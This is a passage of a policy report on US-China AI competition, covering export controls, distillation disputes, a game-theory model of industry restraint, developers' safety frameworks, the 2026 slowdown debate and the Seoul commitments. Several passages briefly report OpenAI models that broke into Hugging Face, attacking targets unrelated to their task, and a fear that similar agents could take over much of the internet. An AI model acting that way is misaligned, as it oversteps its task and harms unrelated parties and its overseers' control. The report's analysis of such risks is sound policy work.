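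*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who argue that openness deals with global AI risks better than barriers do. But three months later, on October 16, China published a draft that would bar Chinese companies from exporting 14 more technologies and restrict their exports of another 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't directed at any particular country.

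Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. This distinction makes sense because only someone who downloads the weights has the technology itself. So if the ministries decide that publishing certain weights counts as export, they could cut the strongest commercial link between the blocs. They may well not want to. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad under closer government oversight.

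The US government has been debating restrictions on Chinese and open-weight models, but it has loosened its export rules. The November rule formally removed a January 2025 control on model-weight exports that BIS had never enforced.

China is a separate market, but in the rest of the world American and Chinese developers compete in one market for a large and probably growing part of the work. This puts the American companies in an awkward position, because they can lose customers at home to Chinese developers but can't win any in China.

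### Knowledge

The bitterest dispute between the two blocs is about distillation, which makes it possible to copy some of a model's abilities without ever seeing its weights. It works like this:

1. A developer collects a large number of prompts for the skill it wants, such as finding errors in programs.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, along with any reasoning that the teacher shows.
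3. It throws out the bad answers, for example programs that fail when someone runs them.
4. It trains its own model, the student, on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights so that each token of the teacher's answer becomes more probable, given the tokens before it.

The last step reduces the sum of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token to which the student gives a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum.

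Distillation is a common and often welcome technique that developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's models when its terms of service forbid it. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling American models and had found ways around its access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed some 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

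Distillation from 16 million exchanges can't replace the basic training of a large model, which still needs chips and engineers. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens (a guess), 16 million of them come to 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. But teaching a specific skill takes far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its R1 model, to make smaller Qwen and Llama models much better at reasoning. By that standard, 13 million exchanges is a lot and 150,000 is not much, though well-chosen examples can be worth many ordinary ones.

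When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company said that R1 had not learned to reason by copying examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some containing text written by OpenAI's models. This is a plausible answer about R1, but it doesn't address what Anthropic says happened later. Chinese officials have called the American accusations groundless and an attack on the country's AI industry. Critics in both countries point out that American developers trained their models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

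The distillation accusations come from competitors with a commercial interest in making them, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. Still, Anthropic gave specific numbers. The delay to Z.ai's large model may indicate how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, although the new chip rule could also explain the delay. American companies now also work together against distillation.

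American companies also learn from Chinese ones, with much less dispute. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to distill it, and in 2025 Nvidia made its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. Chinese developers also tend to publish detailed accounts of their training methods.

The American and Chinese industries are close to being one industry in what they know, although companies disagree about what they may take from one another. A discovery in one country usually helps companies in the other within months. This has a drawback for safety, because abilities can spread without the precautions that came with them. A developer that distills Claude can remove every refusal from the training data, and its model will then learn Claude's skills without learning to refuse. Safety methods can spread too, but only if developers choose to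 use them. Publishing them at least does a company little harm, since it loses less when a rival learns how to test for dangerous abilities than when the rival learns how to produce them.

### Risk

A model can cause serious harm outside the country where it was developed. Someone in Brazil can use a Chinese model on a rented American computer to attack a hospital in Germany. If a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, the virus will spread in both the United States and China. Export controls and access bans do little to stop harm from crossing borders, except where they keep a model from becoming capable enough to cause it.

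The Hugging Face intrusion is imperfect evidence here because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so the harm stayed within one bloc. But OpenAI's models hadn't been aimed at Hugging Face, and the victim's location played no part in the incident. Chinese developers distribute their models through Hugging Face, so more serious damage to it would have hurt them too.

Both governments seem to accept that they share some of the risk. On the day China announced its draft export controls, PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported progress on a system for the two to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

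Companies also need to know whether they would share the blame for another company's accident, which has varied in past disasters. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italy held a referendum and closed its nuclear power stations, though none of them used the Soviet design that had exploded. Nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War concluded that an accident anywhere would hurt them all, and in 1989 they founded an association whose members review the safety of one another's plants. But when contaminated infant formula poisoned hundreds of thousands of Chinese babies in 2008, parents in China turned to foreign brands, so the disaster helped those competitors.

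If a Chinese open-weight model contributed to a catastrophe, frightened voters might demand limits on all advanced AI, or American companies might persuade Congress to ban only the Chinese models. The second outcome is quite likely while the US government treats Chinese models as a security problem. The American and Chinese industries therefore share the risk of physical harm but may not share a reputation. An American developer has good reason to want DeepSeek's models to be safe, but it can't count on either company's customers to punish both companies when one is careless.

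## When restraint in one country survives competition from the other

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026 that the United States can't pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The claim is plausible, since a careful company can lose business to a careless one anywhere in the world. But competitors sometimes keep costly agreements for years, even when other companies never join. A simple model from game theory shows when such agreements can last.

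### A repeated game

Suppose several companies have agreed to a costly rule, for example to delay each new model until outsiders have tested it. The game goes in rounds, each perhaps as long as it takes to develop a model. In each round a company earns

- r if every company keeps the rule,
- t if it alone breaks the rule, or
- p once restraint has collapsed and nobody keeps the rule.

Breaking the rule is more profitable than keeping it in the short run, so t is greater than r. A collapse hurts everyone, perhaps because it brings accidents or a ruinous spending race, so r is greater than p. In each round the other companies notice a breach with probability q, and once they notice, they all abandon the rule for good. The weight a company puts on the next round is δ (delta). If δ is 0.9, $100 next round is worth $90 now. A company may have a low δ because it is impatient, or because it might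 not be around for the next round.

A company that always keeps the rule earns r + δr + δ²r and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − δ). Let V be the value of breaking the rule in every round until somebody notices. The company earns t now. After that, with probability q it earns p forever, and otherwise it is back where it started:

V = t + δ[q·p/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)·V]

Keeping the rule is worthwhile if r/(1 − δ) is at least V. Solving for V and simplifying gives

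δ·q·(r − p) ≥ (1 − δ)·(t − r)

The left side reflects what the company risks by causing a collapse, and the right side what it gains from the breach. Rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

δ ≥ (t − r) / [(t − r) + q(r − p)]

The table shows the lowest δ at which restraint can last, for some invented payoffs.

| Case | t, r, p | Others always notice (q = 1) | Others notice a quarter of the time (q = 0.25) |
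|---|---|---|---|
| No outsiders | 5, 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Outsiders take 1 from companies that all show restraint | 5, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Outsiders take 1 from every company in all circumstances | 4, 2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| No outsiders, but a breach is worth far more | 20, 3, 1 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

If δ is simply the chance that the game continues, a threshold of 0.5 means companies must expect at least two rounds in total. At 0.8 they must expect at least five, and at 0.92, at least thirteen.

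Leakage is the part of the benefit of restraint that is lost because firms outside the agreement do not hold back. Leakage that cuts r from 3 to 2 removes half the advantage of restraint over collapse. Firms then gain more from a breach and lose less from a collapse, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even when every breach is detected.

Foreign competition causes leakage only to the extent that a rule makes companies lose more business to outsiders than they otherwise would. If Chinese companies take the same amount of business from American companies whether or not the Americans show restraint, the thresholds don't change.

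Good monitoring can also make up for leakage. With these numbers, an agreement that loses half its benefit to outsiders but where every breach is detected (0.75) is slightly easier to sustain than one with no leakage where a quarter of breaches are detected (0.80). So an American agreement may last longer than a worldwide one if the companies can check compliance with the American agreement but not the worldwide one.

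The number of companies matters too, especially if a company can win the whole market by breaking the rule. Suppose n companies split the profit equally while they keep the rule, a company that breaks it takes the whole profit for one round, and no one profits after the rule collapses. If the others always notice a breach, the threshold is 1 − 1/n. That is 0.67 for the three American leaders, and 0.9 if Remler's seven Chinese developers join them.

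The model makes strong assumptions: the companies are identical, their payoffs never change, outsiders don't respond to what the insiders do, and nobody forgives or renegotiates after a breach. Real companies might well forgive or renegotiate, which would weaken the threat of collapse. The model also counts only profit, so it leaves out the harm to everyone else and executives who care about safety for its own sake. Even when δ is above the threshold, restraint may never begin, because if everyone expects the others to break the rule, breaking it is the best response.

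Most importantly, the model leaves out false alarms. If in each round there is also a probability f that the companies wrongly conclude somebody cheated and restraint collapses, the fraction's denominator falls by f(t − p). With the original payoffs and q = 0.25, the threshold reaches 1 when f = 0.125, so restraint can't last however patient the companies are. American and Chinese companies that suspect each other of cheating could easily have a false-alarm rate that high.

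### Rules that need reciprocity

Following some safety rules is in a company's own interest. A developer that tests its models finds faults before its customers do and has a defence if someone sues. In the model's terms, t is lower than r, so a company gains nothing by being the only one to break the rule, and restraint doesn't require patience or monitoring.

By contrast, a company that slows development alone bears all the losses, and the public gets little extra safety if competitors soon build the same thing. Withholding weights also depends on competitors doing the same, at least for companies that would otherwise publish them. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the weights secret. Z.ai and Moonshot win users abroad mainly through free downloads, and if one of them stopped publishing, programmers could use the other's models. One company that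 publishes equally capable weights can undo most of the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

Under a safety framework, testing for dangerous abilities may be worth the expense to a company, but acting on the results can mean delaying a product while competitors release theirs. A company could therefore be sincere about testing and still have good reason to make its response to the results depend on what others do.

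A table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do in one column, and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep at least its present protections, which include software that screens requests, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and measures against theft of the weights. For more capable models, it recommends that the industry make weights hard to steal, even for well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to reach that standard alone.

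Outsiders can also make a rule more expensive for the companies that follow it. In the same policy, Anthropic argues that companies under a credible common safety regime wouldn't need to protect their model weights from each other. They would still have to guard against everyone else, and would have to spend more on security as those outsiders became more capable.

Competition can sometimes give a company reason to keep a reciprocal rule even if its rivals don't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic, which he runs, tries to create this incentive through recruitment. When candidates say they joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing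 the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice just to show that they fit in, which would mislead other employers about how much it matters. This pressure is probably weaker between the two countries than within either, since few engineers choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

### What developers have promised about their rivals

Two American developers have safety frameworks that take competitors' actions into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause has four conditions: OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective"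 level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In a later document on its legal obligations, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The conditions should prevent OpenAI from dropping its safeguards the first time a Chinese company publishes a risky model. But they also weaken deterrence, because a competitor that expects only a mild response has less to lose by cutting corners. In the model, a milder collapse that leaves p at 2 instead of 1 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67.

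Anthropic's change went further. Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, it turned some of those promises into recommendations for the industry, as GovAI's outside analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Its reason was the collective-action problem in the game. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

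Version 3.4, from July 2026, requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risks are contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have such models, or are close to having them, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

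These promises leave a large gap, because neither would apply if OpenAI were close behind Anthropic and one Chinese developer had poor safeguards. Anthropic would still have to keep the protections it promises unconditionally. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

OpenAI may relax its requirement if a competitor is careless, while Anthropic starts with a lower requirement and raises it if competitors are careful. Both approaches give the least careful frontier developer some influence over the others. To apply them, OpenAI and Anthropic also need to know what that developer is doing, but companies publish very different amounts about their safeguards.

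### The debate over slowing down

In 2026, American developers openly discussed slowing down. In June, Anthropic said that slower development "would likely be a good thing", though a pause would be extremely hard to enforce (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Then more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when a country's developers build AI above a given level of capability. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry had common safety standards.

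Amodei (2026) made the fullest proposal on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors since roughly the summer, and development had become drastically faster. The second was that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had acted as a determined group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar group, if it were as capable as models 6 to 12 months later, could take over much of the internet.

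His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

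Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, giving evaluators access, without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI made the same commitment, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). In the model, these evaluators raise q, which makes the second step, a slowdown, easier to sustain. Giving them access is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so it isn't surprising that companies agreed to it first.

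Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported pacing too. Altman told Fortune that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. China's foreign ministry responded the same day, calling the discussion fearmongering that would disrupt global AI governance.

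China was replying to an offer to slow down together that, from Beijing, looked like a request to stay behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He had warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026).

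Some critics doubted the companies' motives. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argues that American companies want to protect their dominance, and points out that they were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and asks whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position, which is a good reason for others to have a say in the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be unsafe or insincere.

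On September 23, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The next steps would be ways for governments to verify one another's commitments and, eventually, a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

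Another speaker, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, thought the greater risk was that a few companies and countries would control AI. Pakistan's representative warned against using safety as a reason to deny technology to others, a common concern among countries that don't build frontier models.

Altman's statement is useful evidence that a company can slow down alone despite competition. OpenAI temporarily stopped some research and training after the Hugging Face incident in July, according to 杨 in *OpenAI与Anthropic联袂呼吁AI放缓与国际协调，与特朗普立场分歧*. But the pause was partial and followed an embarrassing failure that OpenAI had its own reasons to investigate, so it doesn't show whether the company would accept a longer delay for the industry's sake.

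The American companies weren't united, either. Roytburg cites an NBC News interview with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as a sign that others in the industry didn't back the call. But a week later, Zuckerberg was at the White House describing the layers of auditing and controls the companies had accepted, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves". The companies thus agreed on rules that didn't require them to slow down, and they did so without waiting for China.

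### Whether Chinese competition makes restraint impossible

Bessent's claim is too strong for most safety rules, and it leaves out competition among American companies. Thorbecke thinks the fiercest pressure on them comes from one another, and the revenue figures support this. OpenAI has far more business to lose to Anthropic than to Moonshot. Anthropic promises in its own policy to delay only when it is in the lead, so a close American competitor is enough to cancel the promise, whatever happens in China.

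American antitrust law is another obstacle. By September 19, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others were facing a suit that accused them of coordinating to slow the technology, according to a headline alongside 杨's article. If the US government wanted American companies to slow down together, it could give them legal protection without asking Beijing.

The American lead also leaves some room for delay, but less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. If the lead is six months, and American developers slow down by a quarter while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and lasts two years. If the Americans slow down by half, it lasts one year. Either way, they gain six extra months in total before China catches up.

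This calculation is probably somewhat pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from if the Americans slowed down. Anthropic also argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which could make it harder for China to close the gap. Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Most precautions take far less than six months. A month of testing before each release would shorten the leading companies' lead by only one month in total, as long as they kept developing the next model during testing.

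To slow down for a year or more, the United States would need to hold China back or persuade it to slow down too. Amodei wants to try both, but tighter chip controls make an agreement less attractive to China. In the model, a Chinese company that expects to remain behind under the rule might earn less from general restraint (r) than from a race (p). If so, no value of δ is high enough to sustain restraint.

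China's position may still be negotiable. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, on the "growing need" for cooperation on AI. Thorbecke reports that Xi has called for keeping AI under human control while objecting to an overly broad idea of national security. Neither statement commits a Chinese company to anything, but Bessent was treating a question as settled when the two governments had barely discussed it. Two weeks later, Bessent himself proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents.

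AI that speeds up its own development could make restraint much harder. If breaking a rule brought a decisive lead, t could be very large. With t at 20, the threshold is 0.89 even if others notice every breach and there are no outsiders. The winner might also end the competition, which would lower δ because the losers could no longer punish anyone. But a decisive lead would tempt OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as much as DeepSeek.

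Bessent's argument is strongest for open weights. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would mainly restrict companies such as Nvidia. Anyone who wanted a capable open model could still download one from Z.ai or Moonshot.

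## The Seoul commitments and the Chinese companies that signed them

In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined 15 other companies in the Seoul commitments, promising not to release a model that is too dangerous. Two more Chinese companies joined in February 2025. The commitments are the closest that American and Chinese developers have come to accepting the same safety rule, so their record is the best evidence so far of how a voluntary rule works across both blocs.

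### What a signatory promises

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four contain the main promises:

1. The company assesses the severe risks of its frontier models before it releases them and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, meaning levels of risk that it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
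3. It says how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting unreleased weights from theft.
4. It says what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If nothing can bring the risk back down, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In the other four paragraphs, the company promises to keep improving these methods, give named people responsibility and resources for them, tell the public how it is carrying them out, and explain what part outsiders play. Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

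The companies choose their own thresholds, which is the commitments' biggest weakness. A developer could keep the fourth promise forever by setting its thresholds so high that no model reaches them. The text suggests that companies consult their home governments about thresholds. Z.ai would consult the Chinese government and OpenAI the US government, and nothing obliges the two governments to give similar answers. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng welcomed them but said that different companies' thresholds needed to be interoperable.

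The definition of frontier AI may also contain a loophole. The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, they would never apply to a company that is always six months behind. Signatories haven't read the definition so strictly. Naver, for example, is well behind the leaders and published a framework anyway.

The commitments allow companies to release open weights, since the security promises cover only unreleased weights. But they are harder for an open-weight developer to keep. A signatory is supposed to consider how well its safeguards will work against foreseeable misuse, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. If a model is acceptable only because it refuses to help with biological weapons, Anthropic can sell access to it and stay below its threshold, but Z.ai would cross the same threshold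 by publishing the weights. The commitments could therefore restrict Z.ai much more than Anthropic.

### Who signed

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the people who drew up the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. They realised the promises would be worth much less without companies from the second most important country in frontier AI. Only Z.ai agreed, and Singer doesn't name the companies that declined.

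On February 7, 2025, the UK government added MiniMax and 01.AI from China and Nvidia and Magic from the United States to its list of signatories. The Paris summit was due to begin the following Monday (MLex, 2025). If the original deadline applied to the new signatories, they had three days to publish a framework.

The table shows all 20 signatories and how many had published a framework by December 2025. The counts come from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

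| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | 9 of 11 (not IBM or Inflection AI) |
| China | Z.ai (as Zhipu) | MiniMax, 01.AI | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | | 1 of 2 (not Samsung) |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | | 1 of 2 (not the Institute) |
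| Canada | Cohere | | 1 of 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | | 0 of 1 |

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and ByteDance have not signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai and MiniMax have, but together they earn only about 24% of what the six leading Chinese companies earn, according to Epoch AI's revenue estimates for September 2026. All seven American developers listed at the start of this report signed, and all have published a framework.

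### Why the other Chinese companies stayed out

Singer suggests two reasons. He cites no company's own account of its decision, so both are inferences from how China usually behaves.

One explanation is that thresholds looked too restrictive. The Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy and wanted to reassure companies after its crackdown on the technology industry during the Covid years. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders had voiced concern about AI safety but put innovation and growth first. The AIIA commitments, domestic pledges that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, provide some support for this explanation. They share much of their wording with the Seoul text but don't centre on red lines as it does.

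However, Z.ai accepted the idea of thresholds and doesn't seem to have suffered for it. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. So by then, at least, the Chinese government can't have objected to such documents in principle.

The other suggested reason is that China prefers to launch its own version of an idea before joining an international one. In 2023, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks. 01.AI followed the same order. It is a signatory in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, dated December 2024, and it joined the Seoul list two months later.

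If this were the main reason, DeepSeek and Alibaba should have signed too. Singer thought in January 2025 that more Chinese companies might sign in Paris. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, still lists DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories. The domestic pledge now looks more like a substitute for the Seoul commitments than a first step towards them.

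Perhaps nobody asked DeepSeek to sign, since it was little known in May 2024, but that can't explain why it was still absent after it became famous in January 2025. The promise to withhold dangerous models may also have deterred companies that depend on offering their models as free downloads, since they had more to lose. But Z.ai and Meta both published weights and signed, while Baidu, whose main models were still closed in 2024, did not sign.

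The companies probably had little to gain from signing. It wouldn't have won them many customers, and the Chinese government set their safety obligations at home.

### What the three Chinese signatories have done

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers) that compliance with the commitments was "patchy" worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. As far as the published record shows, this is still true.

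Z.ai had published no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It could afford to write one. CAISI puts the company's value at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Magic, a much smaller start-up, published a framework.

Z.ai also can't easily argue that its models are too weak to count as frontier AI. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in August 2026, one point behind GPT-5.6 Sol and three behind Claude Opus 5. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 got the top score on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known security flaws.

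With GLM-5.3, Z.ai came closer to doing what it had promised. On August 14 it announced that it would delay publishing the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and that until then only selected security partners would have access to the model's most sensitive abilities. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

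Z.ai's delay was unusual because of the reason the company gave, which suggests that it had at least asked whether the model was too dangerous to publish. The length of the delay was unremarkable, since Moonshot, which hasn't signed the Seoul commitments, took twelve days to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

But Z.ai hadn't said in a framework what result would have stopped the release. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for its predecessor. If Z.ai had published a threshold, outsiders could at least have checked the score against it. Without one, they can't tell whether the two weeks were a test that the model could have failed or just a head start for defenders. A head start is still useful, since security partners can repair flaws before attackers find them.

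While Z.ai was still holding back the full model, it published the weights of a smaller one, GLM-5.3 Flash. It has since posted the full model on Hugging Face. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the model once it was released.

In December 2025, METR listed MiniMax among the signatories without a framework, and the company doesn't appear to have published one since. It is still training models, and its M3.1 Flash was popular on OpenRouter in October 2026. MiniMax may be further from the frontier than Z.ai, but it is one of the leading Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade MiniMax, so the company's lack of a framework gets less attention.

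**01.AI** was on the same list and also seems to have published nothing since. It had probably stopped training frontier models, the work the Seoul commitments were meant to govern, just before it joined them. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in January 2025 that the company would no longer pursue the very largest models, and within months it was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models.

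Twelve of the 17 signatories from outside China have published a framework. This is a much better record than that of the Chinese signatories, though a framework may contain little. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling 2025) scores the published frameworks and calculates that a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still score only 51%, almost three times the median. The Future of Life Institute also found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

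### What the arrangement lacks

Nobody runs the Seoul commitments. The text doesn't set up a secretariat or name anyone to receive reports, answer questions or decide whether a framework is good enough. The UK government keeps the official list of signatories on its web page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which records only one update, the addition of new names in February 2025.

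Signatories promise to be open about what they are doing, but not on a set timetable or in a standard form. They may withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would harm them more than it would benefit society. They should then share the details with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. This could work reasonably well within one country, but Z.ai could give Beijing a full account of its tests without American companies such as OpenAI learning anything about them.

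The text also has no procedure for removing a company. Inflection AI and 01.AI are both still on the list, although most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft two months before it signed. The official list doesn't show which companies have kept their promises, which have broken them, and which have left the business. METR and the Future of Life Institute have to work that out from public documents and, in the Institute's case, a survey.

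In the repeated game of the previous section, a costly rule lasts only if companies notice a breach and respond to it. A missing framework is about the easiest breach to notice (q is close to 1), since anyone can look for the document. But no signatory seems to have treated Z.ai or Mistral any differently for missing the deadline, and better monitoring doesn't help if nothing happens after a breach.

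A government could make up for some of this by turning the promises into law. Britain's new government said in 2024 that it would regulate the most advanced developers, but a year later it hadn't done so (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Even if it had, a British law would have limited power over a company in Beijing that gives its models away.

### What a Chinese signature has changed

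Signing the Seoul commitments doesn't seem to have made Z.ai much safer than its Chinese competitors. The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers gave it 0.88 out of a possible 4.3, and Alibaba, which hasn't signed, got 0.87. The reviewers attributed both scores mainly to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. DeepSeek, which also hasn't signed, scored 0.47, so scores vary somewhat among Chinese companies, but not according to who signed. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee a better score either, since xAI has one and scored 0.65.

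Z.ai is somewhat more open than the other two Chinese companies in the index and was the only one of the three to answer the Institute's survey. But a company that is more willing to talk to foreigners would also be more willing to sign their commitments, so Z.ai's signature may be a result of its openness rather than the cause.

The same doubt applies to the delay of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had other reasons to be careful. OpenAI and Anthropic were already restricting access to their best hacking models, which gave it an example to follow. According to Axios, the Trump administration also seemed to be considering rules for open models. Z.ai was also presenting GLM-5.3 as a gift to defenders, and it announced on the same day that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws in other people's software. Any of these could have led to a two-week delay even if Z.ai had not signed the Seoul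 commitments.

Critics can at least point out that Z.ai and MiniMax agreed to write frameworks when they signed, whereas they still have to argue that DeepSeek should write one. This has been weak pressure so far, since Z.ai is now nearly two years late.

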